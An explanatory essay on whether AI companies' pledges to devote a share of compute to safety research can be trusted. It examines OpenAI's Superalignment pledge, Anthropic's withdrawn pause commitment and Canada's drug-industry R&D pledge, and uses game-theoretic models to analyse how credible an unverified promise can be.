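# Promising a Share of Compute to AI Safety When No One Can Check

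## What it means to promise a share of compute

A compute-share pledge is a promise by an AI company or a government to devote a stated fraction of its computing power to making AI systems safe. OpenAI made the best-known one in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promising to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Aligning such AI means getting systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. Half a dozen sources familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team assigned to it never received that compute.

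Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made a larger request, calling on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, was published in *Science* in May 2024. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and they argue that training bigger models will not by itself solve the open problems.

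### Compute and the competition for it

Compute is the processing that AI chips do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats the word as an umbrella term, and two of its meanings matter for a pledge: the stock of chips a company can use, and the work those chips do over time. Work is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Because some chips are much faster than others, analysts convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a well-known chip.

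Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from roughly 100,000 two years earlier, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million. Over two weeks, 1.7 million such chips can deliver about 570 million GPU-hours. One percent of that is equivalent to 17,000 chips running around the clock for the same two weeks.

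Even so, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that customers want more compute than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A company short of compute cannot quickly buy more, because suppliers want contracts of several years and data centers take years to build. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports. The same article says that Google spent $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. If a researcher of that standing can lose compute to another project, a safety team can too.

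Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts what a leading AI company does with its chips into three uses. Capability research makes models more able. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. Serving customers means running finished models for the people who pay for them, which engineers call inference. Gan writes the constraint as

x + s + i = 1,

where x, s and i are the shares going to capability research, safety research and customer inference. The equation is trivial, but it has a consequence that pledges tend to pass over: every point added to s has to come out of x or out of i. A company that takes the chips from its customers can honor a safety pledge in full and develop stronger models exactly as fast as before. A rival who worries about speed would want to know which of the two had paid.

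Anthropic would give up a lot by taking chips from either paying customers or research. According to figures Tom's Hardware took from the filing, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion of revenue, almost seven dollars for each dollar spent serving them. The next dollar spent on chips might earn less than that average, but presumably still a good deal, because customers are already waiting. Yet Anthropic put at least 66 percent of its compute spending into training, research and internal use, and at most 27 percent into paying customers, which suggests that it values using chips for research even more than the sales they could bring.

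Most capability research happens outside the giant training runs that produce new models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. This makes an auditor's job harder, because a company's research compute is split among many jobs of all sizes, with safety experiments mixed in.

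### Three kinds of safety work

"Safety" also covers activities that use compute in quite different ways. Safety research looks for methods, such as ways to supervise a system that outperforms its supervisors or to work out what is going on inside a model. The compute it needs depends on what the researchers want to try. Safety testing means running a particular model to find out whether it is dangerous or misbehaves, so it uses more compute when there are more models or the tests are more thorough. Safeguards that operate during use, such as classifiers that screen customers' requests for signs of misuse, use more compute as traffic grows. If traffic to a company's product doubles, its classifiers will use roughly twice as much compute, even if its safety research makes no progress.

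OpenAI's pledge covered only one branch of research. The announcement describes the work on superintelligence as an addition to the company's existing efforts on the safety of current models and on misuse, so neither testing ChatGPT nor screening its users would have counted toward the 20 percent. Bengio and colleagues defined their category much more broadly. Their list of problems includes oversight, robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment, defenses against AI-enabled attacks, and methods to reduce bias. Research on better classifiers would count. The daily cost of running them probably would not, since companies would not normally book it as R&D, although "ensuring AI safety and ethical use" is loose enough that a company could try to include it.

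### Numerator, denominator and period

A share of compute is a fraction, so a company that promises one has to specify the numerator, the denominator, and the period over which to total both.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which companies would publish audited figures, perhaps every two weeks, and illustrates it with an imaginary company. The company uses 19 percent of its GPU-hours to serve customers and another 2 percent to serve customers whose data feeds back into training. Safeguard classifiers take 4 percent, capability R&D 64 percent, and non-capability R&D 4 percent. The remaining 7 percent is idle, which covers spares, downtime, and new racks not yet in service. A generous assumption is that all the non-capability R&D is safety research.

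| What counts as safety | Out of what | Fraction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-capability R&D | All compute | 4/100 | 4.0% |
| Non-capability R&D | Compute in use | 4/93 | 4.3% |
| Non-capability R&D | R&D compute | 4/68 | 5.9% |
| Non-capability R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8/100 | 8.0% |
| Non-capability R&D and classifiers | R&D compute and classifiers | 8/72 | 11.1% |

The company could truthfully announce 4 percent or 11 percent without reassigning any chips. The table doesn't cover every choice. The 2 percent that serves customers and then feeds training has two uses, and Dean and Larsen count it as capabilities, which would raise the R&D total to 70 and lower 5.9 percent to 5.7.

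If "budget" in the one-third proposal means compute, safety would get a third of the 68 points, or about 22.7. The company would have to move nearly 19 points from capability work to safety, leaving a little over 45 for capability. But Bengio and colleagues also describe their third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, and parity here would mean 34 points each. The two descriptions agree only if a good part of the R&D budget goes to neither purpose. Treating a budget as compute is also a stretch, because budgets cover salaries too. Some safety research depends more on people than on machines, a caveat that Anthropic attaches to its own figures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A company could therefore meet a one-third target in money while falling well short of it in GPU-hours.

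The size of a promise also depends on whether it refers to compute on the day of the announcement or to compute as it accumulates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that pace, a fifth of the chips a company holds today is 5 percent of what it will hold in a year and 1.25 percent of what it will hold in two. OpenAI's wording was "secured to date", but the South China Morning Post reported it as a fifth of the compute the company "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take for a promise many times larger.

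The period a pledge covers can also weaken it. If a company promises safety research 20 percent of the compute it uses over four years, and its use quadruples each year from 1 unit to 4, 16 and 64, it owes safety research 17 of the 85 units. It could give nothing for three years, then 27 percent of its compute in the fourth, and still keep its promise. A very short period can mislead too, because one week may not resemble the next. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's disclosure that about 6 percent of its AI research compute went to safety, a figure that covered a single sample week in July 2026.

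### Countable chips and hidden purposes

Even if a company settles all of this and publishes a precise promise, other people still have to decide whether to believe it. Economists and political scientists call a promise a credible commitment when others have reason to expect the promiser to keep it even once doing so becomes burdensome. Compute pledges are open to doubt because a company makes them when it thinks it can spare the chips, but still has to honor them when a competitor releases a stronger model.

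The doubt affects more than the company's reputation. Bengio and colleagues argue that without breakthroughs in safety research, developers must choose between building systems that may be unsafe and falling behind competitors who accept more risk. A developer could set aside chips for safety without fear of falling behind if it trusted its rivals to do the same. If it suspects they are bluffing, it has a reason to keep racing, and seeing it race gives them the same reason.

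The obvious remedy is verification, a way for outsiders to check whether the promiser is keeping its word. Part of this looks manageable because AI chips are physical objects that sit in large buildings and draw a great deal of power, and a data center's software can log what runs on them and for how long. According to a UN brief on verification (2025), one useful property of compute is that outsiders can measure it by technically workable means. Gan adds that cloud providers can tell whether a customer's job is training or inference.

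The purpose of a job is much harder to see. A lab might do two training runs on the same model, one to make it refuse requests for help with a chemical weapon and the other to make it better at chemistry. Both runs may use the same chips and much the same software for the same number of hours, so a meter on the rack would record no difference. An inspector would need to look at the data, and perhaps ask the researchers what they were trying to do. Sometimes they would truthfully say that a run was meant to improve both safety and capabilities. OpenAI's alignment plan was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which could presumably do other AI research too. Dean and Larsen have tried to separate capability work from everything else, but they concede that the line is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

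Arms control faced a version of this problem in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

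People disagree about how much a compute pledge can achieve when no one can check it. Some think rivals learn nothing from such a pledge, because a company that planned to break it would say the same thing. Others think a company can make its pledge credible without opening its data centers, either by taking a visible step that would be too expensive for a company planning to cheat, or by making the pledge where a false statement brings legal liability. Advocates of auditing want companies to report their compute use publicly and regularly, with an independent checker inside the company. Between hostile states even that may not be enough, so people who study such agreements look to physical evidence from chips and data centers. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can reliably separate safety work from capability work, and how accurate a check must be before it is worth relying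 on. A more basic question is whether companies should be asked to promise a fixed share for safety at all.

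## What became of promises that no one could check

OpenAI announced its compute pledge on July 5, 2023, and disbanded the team at the center of it in May 2024. The pledge was supposed to last four years, so it does not expire until July 2027. People who worked with the team say the company broke the pledge. OpenAI insisted in 2024 that it was still honoring the pledge, and the wording is loose enough that neither side can easily prove the other wrong.

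### OpenAI's 20 percent

The original announcement could be read as promising the compute either to one team or to a whole research problem. OpenAI opened by introducing a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, and dedicating the compute "to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute to the whole problem of aligning superintelligence, called the new Superalignment team its main bet, and said it expected many teams to contribute. The opening seems to have made the stronger impression. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told its newsletter subscribers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

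OpenAI's teams got their chips from a budget that management reassessed every quarter. They could also request "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the Fortune article based on the half-dozen sources, reports that the team's budget never came close to 20% and that leadership routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

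Several sources connected the shortage to office politics. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman got his job back, and Sutskever never returned to work. According to Kahn, this left the team without the only member who had enough standing to argue for its chips. Five sources said access to compute got worse after that November, while one said it had been bad from the start. Either way, the public promise of 20 percent gave the team little to bargain with at the quarterly meeting.

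Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024. Leike resigned days later and wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

Two years later, in April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and the blogger thezvi quotes its passage on the pledge in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the new team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so the announcement may have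 benefited OpenAI whether or not the team received the promised compute.

These accounts are consistent but not fully independent. The four sources may overlap with Fortune's six, and all of them saw the matter from the team's side. Most are anonymous, and none has published usage logs. They also took a risk by talking. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticize OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Still, for most of a year, the only people who could check the pledge had a strong financial reason to keep quiet about it.

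### OpenAI's defense

Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to keep up with each new model. But they wanted that work to involve tight feedback and rigorous testing of models under development, with less weight on theorizing about how to make future ones safe. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm rather than keep them isolated. OpenAI also disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved its better hardware for work that made money, as thezvi notes. The company may sincerely hold all of these positions, but an outsider can't tell from them how much compute the team had.

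In a US Senate letter (2024) dated July 22, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was dedicating if not. The senators left out the words "secured to date", so they described a larger promise than OpenAI had made.

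Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would uphold the pledge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He did not say what percentage it was spending. In his letter, he described the pledge as devoting at least 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "had secured" to AI safety over several years, and maintained that the company had always meant this for safety efforts across the company rather than for one team. Altman described the pledge more broadly the next day, writing in a post that NDTV reproduces that at least a fifth of "the computing resources" would go to safety work "across the entire company".

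OpenAI's position on the team has some support, since the 2023 announcement did say that many teams would contribute. The company has a much weaker case for extending the pledge to safety in general, because it could then meet part of the 20 percent target with work it was already doing on ChatGPT's safety and on misuse. Altman's version also left out the date that limited which compute the 20 percent applied to. Taken literally, he promised a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would ever use, far more than the company had offered in 2023, although probably nobody at OpenAI budgeted compute based on his post on X.

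### How 20 percent can come to 1.3

One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20 percent. The company might have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

To see how much these differ, suppose OpenAI's compute doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 2, 4 and then 8, for a total of 15. The table gives the share of each year's compute that safety would receive.

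| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the company runs | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the first year's fleet, running for four years | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the first year's fleet each year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% of the first year's fleet for three years, then 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.75% | 1.3% |

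In the second row, safety gets 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 out of 15 over the four years. In each of the bottom two rows, it gets 0.2 units in total, a fifth of one year's work by the original fleet, and only the timing differs. Doubling is a cautious assumption. With the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, safety's share over the four years would be 0.9 percent in the second row and 0.2 percent in the bottom two.

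The Superalignment team existed for ten months, all in the pledge's first year. If it received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, OpenAI gave it a tenth or less of what the pledge required on the first two readings, and well below the required amount on the third. On the last reading, OpenAI was on schedule, and most of the compute would fall due in the year that began in July 2026. That reading is strained, since OpenAI called the problem urgent, but the pledge's wording allows it.

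Even someone with the team's complete usage records would struggle to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise. The announcement did not state how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so there would be no total to compare the team's usage with. It is also unclear whether "secured" included chips on order or only those already running. And a count of raw chip-hours would overstate the team's share if the team really was working on the oldest cluster. A promise to give a named team a specific number of H100-hours by the end of each quarter would have avoided these problems, and outsiders could have seen before the end of 2023 whether OpenAI had kept it.

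None of this shows that OpenAI wrote the pledge loosely on purpose. thezvi thinks the effort was fake from the beginning, and Murati's reported remark lends that some support. But the record could look the same if OpenAI meant the pledge in July 2023 and then ran short of chips.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in September 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy based on "AI Safety Levels", which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organization GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original clause, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outstripped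 its safety procedures. Like a compute pledge, this was an offer to slow down when competitors might not.

Anthropic removed the commitment on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. The least familiar of the several reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) is that the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, although it had expected to. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not good evidence that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

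Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly, that Washington had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that some of the old policy's safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example, it cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

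Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this had not happened yet. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

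The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It will publish safety goals and grade its own progress toward them, but it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It will also publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. A few commitments apply only when Anthropic "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". It is hard to see how it could have that confidence while no developer can look inside another's data centers.

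People can disagree about how badly this reflects on Anthropic. To meet the old policy's third safety level, the company built classifiers that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and it put the full set of safeguards into operation in May 2025. It had also said from the start that the policy would change. But Anthropic says that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the safeguards would have been hardest to provide. It therefore kept the promise while the burden was, in its own words, reasonable, and withdrew it before the burden became severe, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused.

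Anyone could see Anthropic's change by comparing the old text with the new one on the day it was published, whereas OpenAI's alleged shortfall emerged only after ten months, through a half-dozen anonymous employees. But seeing a promise disappear does little to help a competitor that has already planned around it. A company could have relied on Anthropic's clause for about two and a half years, starting in 2023.

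### A wider look at the industry

Two companies are a small and probably biased sample, because reporters have more reason to write about a promise that failed than about one a company quietly kept. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, graded nine companies in the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

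Anthropic still came first, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on published policies, research and company disclosures, and on a survey that five of the nine companies completed.

With that method, reviewers can establish that a company has rewritten a pause clause, because both versions are public, but not how it allocates its compute. A company that kept its policy unchanged and ignored it would look better on this measure than one that revised its policy openly, which may be a little unfair to Anthropic. As Axios points out, the panel also includes several prominent researchers and advocates who already worry a great deal about advanced AI. This could affect the grades, though it should matter less for the finding that four companies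 had changed their texts. Those four companies were watching each other when they retreated, and once one company drops a burdensome promise, its rivals have a ready excuse to do the same, so they aren't four independent cases.

### A spending share that a regulator published

No AI company's compute pledge can yet be judged against years of independent figures, but a similar promise by the Canadian drug industry can. The industry promised to spend a fixed share of its money on something the public wanted, and a government agency has published the result every year since 1988.

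In 1987 Canada changed the rules on compulsory licensing, which lets other manufacturers make a patented drug without the patent holder's consent. Part of the aim was to encourage pharmaceutical research. In response, the association of brand-name drug companies publicly committed to raise its members' spending on research and development from 4.9 percent of sales to 8 percent by the end of 1991 and 10 percent by the end of 1996, as Duncan and Blaker (1991), in *R&D Expenditures in Canada and Other Countries*, recount. (The agency's own reports date the commitment to 1988.)

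The agency is the Patented Medicine Prices Review Board, or PMPRB. Under the Government of Canada's *Patent Act* (1985), it must report each year the percentage of sales revenue that companies with patented medicines spend on research in Canada, both for each company and in total. PMPRB's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the whole series, from which these years are taken:

| Year | R&D as a share of sales |
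|---|---|
| 1988 | 6.1% |
| 1991 | 9.7% |
| 1993 | 10.6% |
| 1995 | 11.7% |
| 1996 | 11.4% |
| 2000 | 10.1% |
| 2001 | 9.9% |
| 2005 | 8.7% |
| 2010 | 6.9% |
| 2015 | 4.4% |
| 2022 | 3.1% |
| 2024 | 4.1% |

The industry passed 10 percent three years early and was well above it on the date it had promised. The ratio then fell below 10 percent in 2001 and has stayed below it since. By 2022 it was half what it was in 1988, the first year in the series.

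Whether that counts as a broken promise again depends on the wording. The companies had said they would reach 10 percent by 1996, and they did. The headline of a PharmaTimes article on the 2011 figures, *Pharma's "nine-year broken pledge to Canada"*, implies that they were also supposed to stay at that level. People who disagree about this can still agree on when the ratio fell below 10 percent and by how much, because they know the ratio for every year.

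They can do so because the Board settled most of the questions that OpenAI left open. It counts only spending that would have qualified for a research tax credit under the rules in force on December 1, 1987, so companies cannot improve their score by relabeling other costs. It excludes market research, sales promotion and routine testing. If a company fails to file, the Board can order it to comply.

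The ratio of R&D to sales depends on how it is measured. For 1988, Statistics Canada calculated 4.4 percent and the Board 6.1 percent, because the two agencies covered different firms and defined R&D and sales somewhat differently, and because only the Board counted research that companies paid others to do. The starting point of 4.9 percent came from the industry's own survey, and Duncan and Blaker suspected that the Board's method would have produced a lower figure. The Board's total also includes companies that never belonged to the association. In 2011, PharmaTimes reported 6.7 percent for members and 5.6 percent for all patent holders, but by 2021 the gap had nearly vanished, with members at 3.5 percent and all patent holders at 3.4 percent in PMPRB's *2021 Annual Report* (2022).

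The share can also fall while spending rises. Between 2020 and 2022 the companies' research spending in Canada grew by 11 percent while their sales grew by 20 percent, so the ratio dropped from 3.4 to 3.1 percent. To reach 10 percent in 2024, they would have had to spend about $3.2 billion instead of the $1.3 billion they reported. An AI company whose fleet doubles every year would find it much harder to keep its share from falling, because it would have to double its safety compute every year.

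The promise was also collective, so any one company could easily leave the spending to others. Of the 101 companies for which the Board could calculate a ratio in 2024, 46 reported no R&D.

Annual publication evidently did not stop the decline. It may have slowed it, or helped to push the ratio up in the early years, but one industry in one country is too little evidence to tell. Even the early success is hard to credit to the promise, because drug companies around the world were putting more of their revenue into research at the time. Duncan and Blaker note a suggestion that Canada was only getting the share of this growing spending that it would have received anyway. The later decline does not seem to reflect an industry losing interest in research. Across the 11 countries with which PMPRB compares Canada, companies spent about 20 percent of sales on R&D in both 2001 and 2022. PMPRB warns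 that those figures may rest on a different definition and are not directly comparable with Canada's, but the trends are very different. The companies could evidently still afford research on that scale, and the law required them to report their Canadian ratio but not to keep it at 10 percent.

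## The case that an unverified pledge tells rivals nothing

Skeptics of compute pledges argue that a rival learns nothing from a promise it cannot check. This argument does not depend on AI companies lying, and it would apply even if OpenAI had delivered every chip it promised. The simplest version needs only two labs and four numbers.

Suppose two labs have each promised a share of their compute to safety research. Each can keep the promise or secretly divert the chips to capability research. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both divert the chips, they race, and each gets 1. If only one diverts them, it pulls ahead and gets 4, and the other gets 0. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

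| | Lab B keeps | Lab B diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A diverts | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A does better by diverting, whatever Lab B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Lab B keeps its promise, and 1 instead of 0 if Lab B diverts. Lab B can reason the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both divert and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their promises.

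If both labs announce beforehand that they will keep their promises, the numbers in the table stay the same, because a lab gives up nothing by making the announcement and nobody punishes it for breaking it. The best choice therefore stays the same too. Economists call a statement like this cheap talk. Hearing it shouldn't make Lab A any more confident that the other lab will keep its promise, because a lab that planned to divert would make the same announcement. The diverting lab gets 4 instead of 1 if Lab A believes the announcement and keeps its own promise.

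Signing a joint document would not help unless someone could enforce it. The Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on game theory distinguishes cooperative game theory, which starts from agreements that could bind the players, from noncooperative theory, which starts from what each player can do and wants. An unverified pledge is made in a noncooperative game, so each party must have its own reason to keep it.

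### When both labs would rather keep their word

The table assumes that a lab would rather win a reckless race than share a careful one. Many people in the industry deny this, since a catastrophe would hurt the winner too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, challenges the usual account and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

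To represent labs like these, swap the 3 and the 4:

| | Lab B keeps | Lab B diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A diverts | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each lab now wants to keep its promise if it expects the other to do so, but still wants to divert the promised compute if it expects the other to divert. It is a Nash equilibrium for both labs to keep their promises, and another for both to divert, because in either case neither lab can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

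Lab A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks Lab B is to keep its promise. If that probability is p, keeping is worth 4p on average and diverting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so keeping is better when p is above one half. A pledge therefore looks much more promising here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because it can work without changing any payoffs if it raises Lab A's estimate above 50 percent.

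The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that it can't do even that. A message carries information only if a player with different plans would have sent a different one. If Lab B plans to keep its promise, it wants Lab A to keep too, because it then gets 4 instead of 0. If Lab B plans to divert, it still wants Lab A to keep, because it then gets 3 instead of 1. Either way, Lab B will say it is going to keep its promise, so Lab A learns nothing about what Lab B will do. Lab A learns only that Lab B wants it to keep, which was already obvious from the table.

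The same objection applies to the remarks at the World Economic Forum. An executive whose company was secretly in a prisoner's dilemma would also want competitors to think everyone preferred to slow down together.

### Whether talk fails in practice

Other economists were less sure of Aumann's argument. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) recount in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* that Joseph Farrell found it compelling if players choose their move before their message, but thought matters unclear if they choose their message first. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later wrote that they saw the argument's force but still suspected that cheap talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate.

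Clark and his coauthors tested this on 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, who each played ten rounds against ten different people. In the game that fits Aumann's argument, two players who both cooperated got 1,000 points each, and two who both played safe got 700 each. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 900. These payoffs rank in the same order as those in the stag hunt between labs. In a comparison game, playing safe earned 800 points whatever the other person did, so someone who planned to play safe had no reason to mislead the other player.

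Without messages, players in both games mostly settled on playing safe. The experimenters then let some groups announce their intentions before each round, and in both games more than 80 percent of the announcements were cooperative. When both players had announced that they would cooperate, both did so 93 percent of the time in the comparison game and 25 percent of the time in Aumann's game.

In Aumann's game, messages still raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, from 5.5 to 18.5 percent. But they also raised the share in which only one player cooperated, from 27 to 47 percent, and that player earned nothing. So a lab deciding whether to trust a rival is arguably worse off hearing an unverified pledge than hearing none.

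Under the Manchester payoffs, cooperating made sense only if a player was at least 87.5 percent sure the other would cooperate, while the labs in the table need only be more than 50 percent sure. This higher threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because the comparison game required 80 percent and talk worked well there.

*Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* reports another experiment on Aumann's argument, with a very different result. Only one player could send a message. When the sender chose a message before choosing an action, a cooperative message led to cooperative play 94 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when nobody could communicate. When the receiver knew that the sender had already chosen an action, messages had no detectable benefit. This fits Farrell's distinction, but the order of message and action can't explain why the two experiments' results differ,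 because the Manchester players also spoke before they chose.

In the experiment, messages stopped working when senders had already made their choices. A company that tells a senator it has been honoring a pledge all along is in that position, while one that announces a pledge before planning its budget is in something like the more favorable one. Schlag and Vida (2015) also model talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions. People playing for a few pounds probably feel more bound by their word than a company with billions of dollars at stake. The experiments don't support the claim that talk never helps, but they give a rival little reason to trust a speaker who would gain from misleading it.

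### A promise made when chips are plentiful

A lab can make a pledge sincerely and still be unlikely to keep it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper about government policy. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want people to live on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. But once people have built houses there, building the dams becomes the sensible choice. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build houses. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is the best plan to announce but later stops being the best one to carry out.

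A lab gets much of the benefit of a compute pledge early. The pledge may attract researchers, please regulators, and perhaps persuade a competitor to slow down. The lab has to set aside the chips later, when it can divert them to other work without immediately losing those benefits. If the competitor really has slowed down, the lab can also gain more by speeding up.

A chip shortage or a rival's stronger model can make diverting compute more tempting. Suppose that in the stag hunt, the payoff from diverting when the other lab keeps its pledge rises from 3 to 5. Diverting is now the better choice whatever the other lab does, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The lab's managers may still care about safety as much as they did when they announced the pledge. A rival that expects the payoffs to change can therefore doubt the pledge even if it thinks the managers are sincere.

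A chip shortage is a different problem from the one Kydland and Prescott described, because the government in their model learns nothing new between announcing its plan and abandoning it. A lab could write an exception for shortages into its pledge, but would find it much harder to write one for a temptation to break the pledge that arises because other people believed it.

### Repeated play needs something to watch

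The usual reply is that labs deal with each other more than once. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every quarter, and each keeps its promise until the other diverts compute, then diverts forever. Let δ be the weight a lab puts on next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. A lab that always keeps its promise gets 3 a quarter, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that diverts gets 4 once and 1 in every later quarter, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good whenever δ is one third or more. This is a low threshold, and labs can meet it without a court or a contract because each fears losing the other's cooperation.

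But Lab B can't retaliate until it finds out. If that takes n quarters, the diverter gets 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/3. With δ at 0.8, the arrangement survives a delay of four quarters but not five. If Lab B never finds out, the diverter gets 4 forever instead of 3, and it will break its promise however patient it is. The labs also need to expect to keep competing for many quarters. If they think one of them may win outright within a year, δ has to be lower, because there may be no later quarter in which to retaliate.

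Labs might not need to see each other's computers. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how a cartel can hold together when its members can't see how much the others produce. They can all see the market price, but a low price might mean either that someone is cheating or that demand is weak. The members can agree to fight a price war for a fixed time whenever the price falls below a certain level. The threat deters cheating, but the cartel still has to fight price wars when demand is weak, because forgiving low prices would make cheating safe.

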